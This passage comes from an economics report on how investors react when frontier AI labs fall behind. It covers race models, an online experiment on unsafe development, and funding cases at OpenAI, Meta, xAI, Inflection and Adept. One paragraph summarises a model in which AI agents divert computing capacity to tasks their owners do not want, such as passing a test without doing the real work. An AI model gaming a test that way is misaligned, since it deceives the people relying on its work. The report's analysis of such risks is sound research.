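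Continued funding is partly rational, because companies that survive to a fifth round are safer than those seeking a second. Investors should therefore drop fewer of them and accept lower returns. This probably doesn't explain everything, because Guler's interviews point to pressures that have little to do with returns. Co-investors, the institutions that supply a fund's money, and politics among the partners all pushed firms to continue. *A study of decision making, capabilities and performance*, Guler's dissertation, adds the limited life of a venture fund to these pressures and concludes that individual biases account for only part of the pattern. Having a committee approve each payment is meant to correct one partner's bias, but it can also let colleagues trade favours.

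### Drug companies with only one drug

The closest parallel to a lab with one main product comes from cancer drug development. A drug goes through three phases of human trials, each usually larger and more expensive than the last, and the company decides after each phase whether to continue. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drugs that entered Phase I between 1990 and 2002. They compared mature companies, which had many drugs, with early-stage companies, which had nothing on the market and often only one drug in trials.

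The early-stage companies were more likely to go on to Phase II but less likely to get beyond it. The difference was largest among those with more than $30 million in cash.

| Type of company | Drugs that entered Phase II within two years | Of those, drugs that entered Phase III within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Mature | 63 of 139 (45%) | 22 of 63 (35%) |
| Early-stage, less cash | 28 of 55 (51%) | 7 of 28 (25%) |
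| Early-stage, more cash | 31 of 41 (76%) | 1 of 31 (3%) |

The drugs that early-stage companies took into Phase II also worked less well. Tumours shrank in about 6% of their patients, compared with 12% at mature companies.

Guedj and Scharfstein blame managers for continuing weak drug trials. Let p be the chance that a Phase II trial succeeds, X the value of success, I the cost of the trial and A what the company could get for the drug if it stopped. Shareholders want to continue only if pX − I is at least A. Managers who would lose their jobs, or whose expertise would lose its value, if the trial stopped get a private benefit b from continuing, so they go ahead if pX − I + b is at least A. Suppose a trial costs $25 million and has a 10% chance of producing $200 million, so it loses $5 million on average. If the drug has no resale value, a manager who values keeping the company alive at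 $10 million will still run the trial if the company has the cash. Otherwise the manager would have to ask investors for the money, and they should refuse. Executives at a mature company can drop one weak drug and advance another, so they have less reason to favour any one drug.

The small companies' results do not seem to come from betting on riskier drugs with larger potential markets. Their drugs were no more novel on average, and adjusting for novelty and market size made little difference. Only seven of their drugs reached the market, which is a small sample, but those averaged $12.7 million in first-year sales, against $99.7 million for drugs from mature companies. A shortage of money for Phase III does not explain the results either. An average Phase III trial cost $86 million, which many small companies could not have afforded alone, but those with less cash reached Phase III far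 more often than those with more.

Rich partners did little to stop weak drugs either. Nearly two-thirds of the early-stage companies' drugs had some kind of alliance at the time of their Phase I trial, often with a large pharmaceutical company that was helping to pay. The drugs with alliances advanced to Phase II about as often as the rest. This suggests that Amazon or Google may not stop a weak project at a lab they partly own.

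The parallel with drug companies is imperfect because a lab can drop one training run and use the same staff and chips for another, while a company that gives up its only drug may have to close. The parallel fits a lab's overall strategy better than any single run. Leaders who have built a company around ever-larger models would find it hard to conclude that the approach had stopped working, and a lab with Anthropic's cash would not need to convince outsiders that it still worked. Alphabet and Meta have other businesses that could use the money, so in principle their executives should find it easier to stop, but they might not, given how much of their spending now depends on AI.

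### When backers abandon a sound project

Investors can also stop too early. In *Financing Risk and Innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) call the prospect of limited future funding "financing risk". This risk can end a good project even when there is no bad news about the project.

Suppose a project needs $100 million now and another $100 million next year, after which it will be worth $300 million. One investor can buy half of it by paying the first instalment, and another can buy the rest by paying the second. If both pay, each makes $50 million. If the second instalment never comes, the project fails and the first investor loses $100 million. The first investor should therefore pay only if the chance of a second instalment is above two-thirds. If enough investors doubt that others will pay, they will not pay either, which makes their doubts correct.

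A setback at one lab could spread these doubts to the others, even those whose models are doing well. *Financing Risk and Innovation* concludes that the most innovative ventures suffer most and that very novel technologies may need "hot" financial markets to get through their early years. Investors in these ventures gain the most from being able to stop after bad news, so they most want to pay in small instalments, which leave a company at risk of running out of money if the market turns.

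A company can protect itself by raising more money at the start. But as Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf point out, this makes investors' option to stop less valuable, because they have already handed over the money when bad news arrives. Anthropic made the same trade-off on a very large scale with its share sales in November 2026. The sales made the company much less vulnerable to a funding panic, but its public shareholders have no later instalment to withhold.

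## Does falling behind a rival push labs towards riskier training?

A setback that lets a rival get ahead can give a lab a reason to gamble, even if the lab has no debt, plenty of cash and patient backers. Labs compete for a few leading positions, and one that expects to finish second with a sensible plan may prefer a riskier plan with a small chance of finishing first.

A trailing lab could spend more, try a less certain line of research or take less care over safety. These are separate decisions, and most economic models of races cover only one of them. Evidence that competition makes labs overspend therefore doesn't show that it makes them less careful about safety.

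### Why a trailing lab might prefer a long shot

Imagine two labs whose customers mostly want whichever model is best. The lab with the better model will earn $40 billion and the other $4 billion. One lab can choose between two training runs. The cautious run will produce a model that scores 100 for usefulness. The risky run has a 25% chance of producing a model that scores 120 and a 75% chance of one that scores 60, so its average score is 75.

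| Score of the rival's model | Lab expects from the cautious run | Lab expects from the risky run |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | $4 billion | $13 billion |
| 90 | $40 billion | $13 billion |

The lab does better to gamble if the rival's model scores 110, because the cautious run would then guarantee second place. If the rival's model scores only 90, the cautious run is certain to win, and gambling would give up that certainty. An unexpectedly good release by the rival can therefore move the lab from the cautious run to the gamble, even though the lab's own plans are the same as before.

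This is because a lab's rewards rise sharply when its model takes first place. If customers paid each lab $200 million for every point its model scored, the cautious run would earn $20 billion and the risky one $15 billion, whatever the rival did.

Cabral and Anderson (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, analyzed a more general version. Two players compete continuously, and each one's income depends on how far ahead or behind it is. They can choose how widely the gap between them swings, but not which way it moves on average. Because income has a ceiling and a floor, a player far ahead gains little from a longer lead, and a player far behind loses little by slipping further. Patient players therefore play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. Both may take risks while the race is close, and one then soon becomes dominant. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition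 when firms Choose Variance*, found conditions under which the leader in a research race picks the safe technology and the firm behind picks the risky one.

The trailing lab is in a similar position to shareholders in an indebted company, whose losses are also limited, but its expected gain from gambling comes at the expense of its rival rather than lenders. In the example, the trailing lab expects to gain $9 billion by gambling, and the leader expects to lose the same amount.

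That should matter to backers with shares in more than one lab, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. An investor who owned a tenth of each lab in the example would collect $4.4 billion whichever run the trailing lab chose, while one who owned a tenth of the trailing lab alone would expect an extra $900 million from the gamble. Customers might like the gamble too. If they always use the best model available, the gamble raises its average score from 110 to 112.5, because they can ignore the trailing lab's model if it flops.

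A long shot can be a different idea rather than a larger or more dangerous run. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two labs with fixed research budgets that choose between two paths, where labs on the same path succeed or fail together. Suppose the leader's path works 50% of the time and the alternative works 40% of the time. A laggard that copies the leader can never close the gap. On the alternative path, it gains a step on the leader 20% of the time and loses one 30% of the time. It gives up some average progress for a chance to catch up, so the leader tends to pull further ahead. The laggard does this only if the second path is nearly as good as the first. Otherwise, both labs take the better path.

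Players in these models can't quit, but a lab's backers can stop paying. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) adds the option to quit. Each player pays a running cost to stay in a contest that only the current leader can win, and may leave for good. The follower takes the risky path, however poor its average return, because only a lucky jump can put it ahead. It quits once the gap becomes too wide. If the risky path is slightly better on average than the safe one, the leader may also take it when the follower is close to quitting, in the hope of driving it out.

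In Liu's model, the follower keeps competing longer when the prize is large relative to the cost of competing. Investors who expect an enormous prize for leading in AI could therefore fund projects that are unlikely to succeed at a trailing lab for years, and then stop quite suddenly.

All these results concern two players, but there are at least five frontier labs. Cabral warned in 2000 that the two-player assumption was important, comparing research races to sailing, where the leader of two boats should shadow the one behind but the best tactics with more boats are much more complicated. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) shows that when more than two investment funds compete over two periods, all of them start by taking the maximum risk, and only the leader has a strategic decision to make later. If labs behaved like that, falling behind would not make them take more risk, because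 they would already be taking as much as they could.

A lab that is behind can also have more to lose when it has many rivals. Suppose second place is worth $30 billion, and a failed run would drop the lab behind several other rivals and leave it with $5 billion. The gamble would then be worth $13.75 billion, less than half as much as the cautious run. This looks closer to the position of the largest labs in 2026. Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly even when its models compared poorly with rivals', so being second for a while was not ruinous.

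### Does competition make labs spend too much?

*Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* models two firms competing through two stages of innovation. In the model, the leader invests more than the follower, but the follower is more likely to choose the riskier path. By that reasoning, a lab that fell behind would spend less than its rival but be more likely to choose a riskier training plan.

A contest between labs can make the whole industry spend too much. In a standard textbook model, labs compete for a fixed prize P, and each lab's expected share of the prize equals its share of total spending. A lab that spends x while its rivals spend X in total expects a profit of Px/(x + X) − x. With n identical labs, each ends up spending P(n − 1)/n². For a prize of $100 billion, two labs would spend $25 billion each, or $50 billion in total. Four labs would spend $75 billion in total for the same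 prize.

If both labs cut their spending to $5 billion, each would still expect half the prize and would be $20 billion better off. But either could then gain by spending a little more than the other, so the cuts would not last without some way to enforce them.

*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, applies contest theory to the AI boom. Firms compete for a few dominant positions that bring in most of the revenue. Each firm counts business it would take from rivals as a gain, but the industry as a whole gains nothing from the transfer, so firms collectively invest too much.

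The paper estimates from company accounts and disclosed deals that the race raises investment to around 1.5 times the efficient level, or around three times where demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract fewer extra sales.

Firms also rush to commit money early to get a head start. Debt and circular financing let them commit more than their own cash allows, but also make a bust more likely. If revenue falls short, firms have to sell specialised AI hardware when few others want it, and their losses grow with the amount they have borrowed. One firm's failure can spread to others through their financial links.

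According to Fortune (2026), BIS economists similarly found in a related analysis that as competition pushes up investment, the sector's total payoff after investment costs falls and could turn negative in adverse scenarios.

The factor of 1.5 is a model's estimate and depends on how much of the revenue the winners capture. If several labs can earn good profits side by side, the race should waste less. The model also explains why both leaders and laggards spend heavily before any setback. It is less useful for predicting what one lab would do after a setback, except that early commitments leave it with more to pay.

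The harm in the BIS model is financial. A lab could buy far too many chips and still test every model thoroughly.

### When safety costs time

The best-known model of safety in an AI race is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2016). As Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), developers make a single, permanent choice, and wanting to finish first can lead them to sacrifice safety.

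A simple example shows how this can happen. Two equally good labs compete for a prize of 100. Each can test its model thoroughly or skimp on testing to save time. Each lab that skimps adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that destroys the prize. If only one lab skimps, it wins the race nine times in ten. The table shows one lab's expected winnings.

| | Rival tests thoroughly | Rival skimps |
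|---|---|---|
| Lab tests thoroughly | 50 | 9 |
| Lab skimps | 81 | 40 |

Each lab expects a higher payoff if it skimps on safety, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skimp and expect a payoff of 40, although each could have had 50 if neither had skimped. Neither lab is behind, so a race can reduce safety without a setback first.

Falling behind could push a lab towards riskier training, because it has less to lose from a disaster. Suppose the chance of a disaster rises by 10 percentage points. If a lab would have a 90% chance of winning the prize without a disaster, its chance falls by 9 percentage points, compared with only 1 point for a lab that would have a 10% chance.

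### An experiment on falling behind

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to act for a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each later round. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2.

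An unsafe move also earned 1.4 points more than a safe one in the same round, whatever the opponent did. But players who made unsafe moves risked losing everything at the end if they won or tied. This risk rose in proportion to the player's share of unsafe moves, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The results did not support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Players with a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about 56% of the time, the same as those with a maximum of 60%. Players' appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices in the race either. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose unsafe development more often, about 64% of the time.

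The claim in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, done after these results. The clearest pattern was that people copied their opponents. In the fullest statistical model, the coefficient for the opponent's last move was 0.607 (p = 0.002). For a player who had just played safe in a race at its average position, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe as if the opponent had played safe.

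The evidence about race position is weaker, too weak to support a general claim that falling behind drives unsafe development. When both players had just played safe, each step a player fell behind went with about 34% higher odds of an unsafe move (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). If the analysis leaves out what the player did in the first round, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113). When the player had just played unsafe and the opponent safe, the estimated relationship reverses, and being ahead goes with more unsafe play.

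The scoring rules could also explain why players who were far behind chose unsafe moves, even if they had no hope of catching up. Someone certain to lose gained 1.4 extra points from each unsafe move at no risk. For someone winning a nine-round race in the 90% group, each unsafe move added 10 percentage points to the chance of losing everything.

The participants played for their own payoffs and had no outside funder who could refuse to pay for the next round. Each setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The experiment is some evidence about how a lab's leaders might react to a rival, but it does not test whether investors would stop them.

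### When a disaster would hurt every lab

A serious AI disaster might destroy the profits of every lab, including the careful ones, so even fierce rivals share a reason to slow down.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose how fast to advance their technology, from a full stop to maximum speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

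Suppose two firms are tied, and their profits would grow at a rate G if both raced. If both kept pace with safety knowledge instead, there would be no danger, but profits would grow at gG, where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed. If racing carries a constant yearly risk λ of losing everything, both firms are better off keeping pace with safety only when λ is greater than (1 − g)G. With profit growth of 10% a year from racing and safety progress at half of top speed, the risk would have to exceed 5% a year before slowing down was the better choice. Two firms that cared only about profit would therefore accept a 4% chance each year of losing everything, even if they could sign a binding agreement to slow down.

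Greater danger does not guarantee restraint. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of danger, racing and pacing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Racing stops being stable only at higher levels of danger. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival finds out.

In the pacing equilibrium, the leader may pause, but a firm that is behind always races. Its racing adds no danger until it catches up, because danger is assumed to depend only on the most advanced technology. That assumption might not hold for real labs, since a trailing lab could do serious damage with a slightly less capable, poorly tested model.

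The labs' restraint in this model also depends on the disaster ending their own profits. They would not hold back to avoid an accident that badly hurt outsiders but left the labs in business.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar problem with three labs, using illustrative numbers. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. The analysis covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering of AI models to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed a rule that maximised their combined value, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

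The labs go too fast because each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and because arriving sooner improves its chance of winning the market. Gan discounts future profits by 0.25% a month. A lab that counted a third of the danger but were not competing for the market would therefore accept a month's delay if it reduced the total cumulative danger by at least 0.75 percentage points. At racing speed, another month would reduce it by 8.3 points, so only the contest can explain why the labs refuse the delay.

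The contest accounts for 65% of the difference in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which one can remove these causes. Its share falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose to race at that speed. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a race, but it does not measure how strong it is.

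Gan's main results concern speed, with safety effort held fixed, but one calculation compares slowing down with putting more computing power into safety. Requiring every racing lab to raise safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, which helps much less than slowing down. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race.

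In this model, one lab's restraint reduces danger much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly. An investor who persuaded a single lab to pause would therefore sacrifice some of that lab's market position for a fairly small reduction in danger. An investor with shares in all three labs would care less about which one won and would bear more of the danger from each, so it would have a stronger reason to support a rule covering every lab.

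Investors can also build too much when no one is racing. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to tasks their owners do not want, such as passing a test without doing the real work. When agents divert more capacity, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. The remaining useful AI work becomes more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to divert less. The "market discipline" in the title refers to this effect of prices, not to investors supervising labs.

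That discipline has limits because diversion also raises the chance of a loss that hits the whole economy. Each investor in AI capacity ignores the small amount that its own investment adds to this chance, so in Pinter's one-sector model, investors can build too much capacity. But in an example with two sectors, they build too little in one, and a small charge on AI capacity helps people if it falls on one sector and hurts them if it falls on the other.

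Pinter also separates spending on capacity from spending on safety. If all firms pay for more checks on their agents but keep the same capacity, people do not necessarily benefit, because wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable. If all firms together shift a little money from capacity to checks, they can reduce the danger without losing any useful production.

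## What have investors done when a lab's models disappointed?

Investors have mostly kept funding labs whose models disappointed. In the best-known cases since 2024, a lab's backers responded to a weak model or a lost lead by giving more money for the same plan, giving more money for a changed plan, offering worse terms, or withdrawing.

"Worse terms" can mean that a lab sells shares for less than in its last funding round (a down round) or for less than it had just asked. None of the rounds below was a down round, but the evidence is limited because private labs rarely publish their terms and many of the figures come from reporters' unnamed sources.

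### OpenAI's code red

On 1 December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Google had caught up with OpenAI by releasing a strong new model, Gemini 3, the month before, though no OpenAI training run had failed. Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier (Fortune, 2025). Altman wanted ChatGPT to become faster, more reliable and more personal. Castanet's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declares 'code red' to improve ChatGPT* reports that, to free up staff, he postponed work on advertising, on agents for health and shopping, and on a personal assistant called Pulse.

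Investors then gave OpenAI the largest private funding round in history. OpenAI announced up to $110 billion on 27 February 2026 while, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI secures up to €93bn in record funding deal* (2026), it was trying to regain its lead from Anthropic and Google. The total reached $122 billion by 31 March. Excluding the new money, investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion in both February and March, 46% above its $500 billion valuation at the time of the code red. The reported March valuation of $852 billion included the new money.

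Much of the money came with commercial agreements. Amazon promised $50 billion, and OpenAI agreed to use two gigawatts of computing capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation*. Amazon also became the only outside cloud provider for Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that run AI agents.

OpenAI changed its plan too. By the time the round closed, it had introduced advertising, which Altman had once called a last resort, and was shutting down its video generator, Sora, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* (the title's figure is in Singapore dollars). It also dropped a planned data centre in the United Kingdom and an extension to one in Texas, and moved computing power to Codex, its coding tool for businesses. These changes focused the company on fewer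 projects, whereas a lab gambling for resurrection would more likely have put the money into a project with a small chance of a large payoff.

Disney withdrew a planned $1 billion investment in OpenAI when OpenAI closed Sora, its video tool. Disney had presumably wanted the tool more than a general stake in AI.

### Doubts two weeks later

By mid-April some of OpenAI's backers were questioning its valuation, according to a Financial Times article that the Irish Times republished as *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts*. An early backer asked why a company with a billion-user chatbot was chasing business customers and called it "deeply unfocused". Another major investor thought the company had been making too many bets and welcomed the change in strategy.

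A third investor, who had backed both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that paying the March price made sense only if OpenAI could list at $1.2 trillion or more. Anthropic looked much cheaper relative to revenue. It was last valued at $380 billion, and its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months. OpenAI's was $25 billion in February. OpenAI's chief revenue officer claimed that Anthropic's accounting inflated its figure by about $8 billion. Even after subtracting that, investors were paying about $17 per dollar of Anthropic's annualised revenue and $34 per dollar of OpenAI's.

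Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, answered the complaints by saying that investors had wanted more shares than the company was selling. That is compatible with the complaints, because the keenest buyers set the price of a round and the doubters can stay out. The doubters had little leverage by then because OpenAI had already closed the round. Amazon had more, because most of its money was still conditional.

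### The autumn 2026 round

OpenAI returned to investors in September, and this time it had to lower its demands.

| Date | Money | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $122 billion committed | $852 billion |
| September 2026 | $30 billion sought | $1.4 trillion |
| October 2026 | $30 billion sought | $1.25 trillion |
| 6 November 2026 | About $11 billion received, $20 billion sought | $1.25 trillion |
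| 12 November 2026 | $15 billion raised, according to CNBC | $1.25 trillion |
| 4 December 2026 | Still working to raise $20 billion | $1.25 trillion |

OpenAI cut the price of its funding round first and the size later, as The Paypers noted. The investment firms Coatue and T. Rowe Price contributed to the first $11 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. CNBC's David Faber reported that OpenAI had raised $15 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. That total probably includes the first $11 billion, which would mean that OpenAI had raised half of what it originally wanted. On 4 December, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*, still described the company as working to raise $20 billion.

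The new valuation was still 47% above March's, but revenue had grown faster. OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter, about 18% more than in the first, according to Kommersant's *OpenAI привлекла лишь $11 млрд из целевых $30 млрд*, so first-quarter revenue must have been about $5.7 billion. Third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Investors therefore valued OpenAI at about 37 times its annualized revenue (quarterly revenue times four) in March and 31 times in the autumn, even though growth had sped up.

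Investors and reporters gave reasons that had little to do with the quality of OpenAI's models. Technology shares had fallen after weak results from Google, Amazon and Intel. Investors worried about the cost of data centres and about new obstacles to building them after the US midterm elections. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that investors were also frustrated by OpenAI's opaque accounts and fast spending. In September OpenAI had told them that its annualised revenue was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had indicated a month earlier. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* reported that some backers were also irritated that OpenAI presented the lower valuation as a benefit to them.

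The Straits Times credited the company's strong third quarter to competitive new models as well as lower prices, so the October price cut is poor evidence of how investors react to a weak model.

The market fall doesn't explain everything either, because Anthropic sold shares in the same market. Its growth had slowed, and in early November prospective buyers were discussing a valuation of $1.2–1.3 trillion, down from $1.5 trillion. Within weeks it listed at about $1.5 trillion and raised far more than OpenAI was seeking, so investors gave Anthropic more money for the same plan after a mild setback. The listing may also have made OpenAI's round harder to fill. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the biggest loser from it.

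### A weak model in November

GPT-6.2 is a better test, because people disliked the model itself. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that one early tester did not recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, though he was very impressed by how well it operated a computer. OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, attributed much of the stall to GPT-6.2.

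*OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users* (Yildirim, 2026) placed the trouble in the third quarter, but revenue rose by nearly half in that quarter. Bloomberg's account, that growth stalled after the quarter ended, fits the figures better. GPT-6.2 may not explain the whole stall, because it came out only in November. OpenAI may also have had too little new to sell, because it had cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests.

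Stock market investors reacted immediately. On 4 December, shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest backers, fell by as much as 10%. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12%, and Nvidia fell 8%, though its chief executive's Senate hearing the day before was also hurting its shares. Anthropic's shares barely moved. If investors had expected OpenAI's customers to switch to other labs, Anthropic should have gained and the suppliers should have lost little. Investors seem more likely to have feared that demand for AI in general would disappoint, which would also make long compute commitments a burden. But one day's prices are weak evidence for this.

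Private investors' reluctance is unlikely to stop OpenAI's next training run, because those who paid in March had already given the company enough money to get through a bad autumn. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. At the 2027 rate, the $5 billion missing from the reduced round would last six or seven weeks, and the full $15 billion gap between CNBC's figure and the original target would last less than five months.

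Still, OpenAI changed its plans. Its president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo to make revenue their "North Star", to consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it, and to favour projects of about six months over those that take two years. In September, Altman had said that OpenAI was delaying its listing so that it could make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. Brockman's memo, by contrast, was meant to prepare the company for closer scrutiny of its business results.

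The memo's approach resembles that of the indebted oil companies that cut exploration and kept drilling where they knew there was oil. A shorter project may be no safer for outsiders, though, because a lab that needs results in six months has less time to test a model and more reason to release one that is only nearly ready.

Unless Amazon has changed its terms, the delayed listing means $35 billion of its investment must wait until 2027 or until OpenAI achieves artificial general intelligence. That is more than OpenAI sought from all its investors in the autumn.

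### Meta and xAI

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 to a weak reception. Critics soon noticed that the version near the top of LMArena, a popular public ranking, was an experimental one that Meta had not released. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI lab. At the start of 2025, Meta expected capital spending of $60–65 billion for the year. It spent about $72 billion, then forecast $115–135 billion for 2026.

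Meta was spending more money on a changed plan, but it did not have to persuade any new investor to pay for it. Advertising covered most of the cost, and Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so unhappy shareholders could do little except sell. Many did on 30 October 2025, when the shares fell 11% after Meta warned that its spending would grow even faster. The shares rose by about 10% the following January, when Meta published the 2026 forecast with strong advertising results. Shareholders seem to have tolerated the AI spending when the rest of the business could comfortably pay for it.

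Meta's decision fits several explanations. Zuckerberg may have been escalating his commitment to a failing effort, or racing for one of a few leading positions. He may also have judged correctly that better AI would improve Meta's advertising, which would be enough to explain the extra spending. Risk-shifting at lenders' expense is the least likely explanation, since Meta was far from bankruptcy.

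xAI is harder to classify. It raised $20 billion in a round that closed in January 2026, and about half of its twelve founders had left by the middle of February. SpaceX had bought the company by then. Humain, a Saudi AI company, put $3 billion into the round and expected its stake to become SpaceX shares, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). An investor in a struggling lab thus ended up owning part of a rocket and satellite business as well.

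The merger valued xAI at $250 billion, slightly more than the roughly $230 billion of its January round. Elon Musk controlled both companies, so the buyer could pay a generous price, as in an inside round. The valuation is therefore little evidence of what outsiders thought of xAI.

SpaceX then began renting chips to Anthropic. This looks like redeployment, moving an asset to whoever can earn the most with it. A company gambling on one great model would have kept the chips for its own training. But the rent can also pay for xAI's next attempt, so the deal doesn't prove that Musk has become cautious about training.

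### Backers who accepted an exit

Two smaller labs stopped competing at the frontier in 2024, and in each case a large company hired much of the lab's staff without buying the business. Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, had raised $1.3 billion in June 2023. Nine months later Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection's investors reportedly got back slightly more than they had put in. In June 2024 Amazon hired the chief executive and much of the team of Adept, which was building AI agents, and licensed its technology for a reported $330 million. Adept had raised about $415 million, and its investors roughly recovered their money. Adept said that continuing to build its own large models would have meant devoting much of its attention to fundraising.

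These are the clearest withdrawals, and they may well have been good decisions. Both labs faced rivals with far more money, and investors had little reason to expect the next model to catch up.

A liquidation preference can also make investors leave too early. Suppose investors have put $400 million into a lab and can either take that amount back before other shareholders are paid or convert their stake into half of the shares. A buyer offers $400 million today. If the lab continues, it has a 40% chance of being worth $1.5 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. The investors would get the full $400 million from a sale but an average of only $300 million from continuing, so they do better by selling, even though the lab as a whole is worth an average of $600 million if it continues.

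| | Investors expect | Founders and staff expect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the offer | $400 million | Nothing | $400 million |
| Continue | $300 million | $300 million | $600 million |

Continuing is worth more overall than selling, but the investors prefer to sell. If the chance of success were only 20%, continuing would be worth $300 million in total, and selling would be the right choice. Investors would sell in both cases, so their willingness to leave Inflection and Adept does not show whether continuing would have been worth more. Founders would normally resist such a sale, but Microsoft and Amazon offered them well-paid jobs.

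Investors who left these labs stayed interested in risky AI research. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025 before releasing anything. In March 2026 Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, raised about $1 billion for AMI Labs to pursue an alternative to large language models.

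These rounds fall outside the four classes because they did not follow a setback at the new companies. They show that funding a company that will probably fail is not, on its own, evidence of risk-shifting. The backers bought shares and had no lenders to pass losses to, and a fund that spreads its money across many companies can sensibly hold a few such companies. Investors disappointed with one approach can also fund a different company to try another, as the AMI Labs case shows.

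### Which explanations fit?

| Case | Response | Explanations that fit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI after the code red | More money, changed plan | Suppliers' profits on sales; race for the lead; good prospects |
| OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Worse terms than it asked, at a higher price than in March | Market fall; doubts about its accounts; fewer suppliers taking part |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | More money, same plan | Good prospects; suppliers' profits on sales |
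| Meta after Llama 4 | More money, changed plan | Race for the lead; escalation; benefits to advertising |
| xAI, 2026 | More money, then a merger and a changed plan | Common control with SpaceX; redeployment of chips |
| Inflection and Adept, 2024 | Withdrawal | Poor prospects; liquidation preferences |

The difference between OpenAI's two rounds gives the supplier explanation some support. Amazon and Nvidia promised $80 billion of the $122 billion in March, about two-thirds. The investors reporters named in the autumn were mostly investment firms, along with SoftBank and a group from the United Arab Emirates. A supplier that expected to recover 11% of its investment as extra profit on sales to OpenAI could have invested at the $1.4 trillion valuation even if it thought the company was worth only $1.25 trillion. OpenAI would have had to spend just over half of the investment with that supplier,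 assuming a 40% profit margin and that half of the sales would not have happened otherwise.

But the market was also falling, OpenAI had just lowered its revenue figure, and business partners were about to put $26 billion into Anthropic. Any of these could explain an 11% price cut, and we can't tell from one autumn's funding round which factors caused it.

Several of the autumn investors also had existing stakes to protect, which makes the price they paid weaker evidence of OpenAI's value. SoftBank, Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz and T. Rowe Price had all invested in March, and SoftBank has put about $65 billion into OpenAI in total, according to CNBC. One adviser's wealthy clients, who had no existing stakes, all declined to invest.

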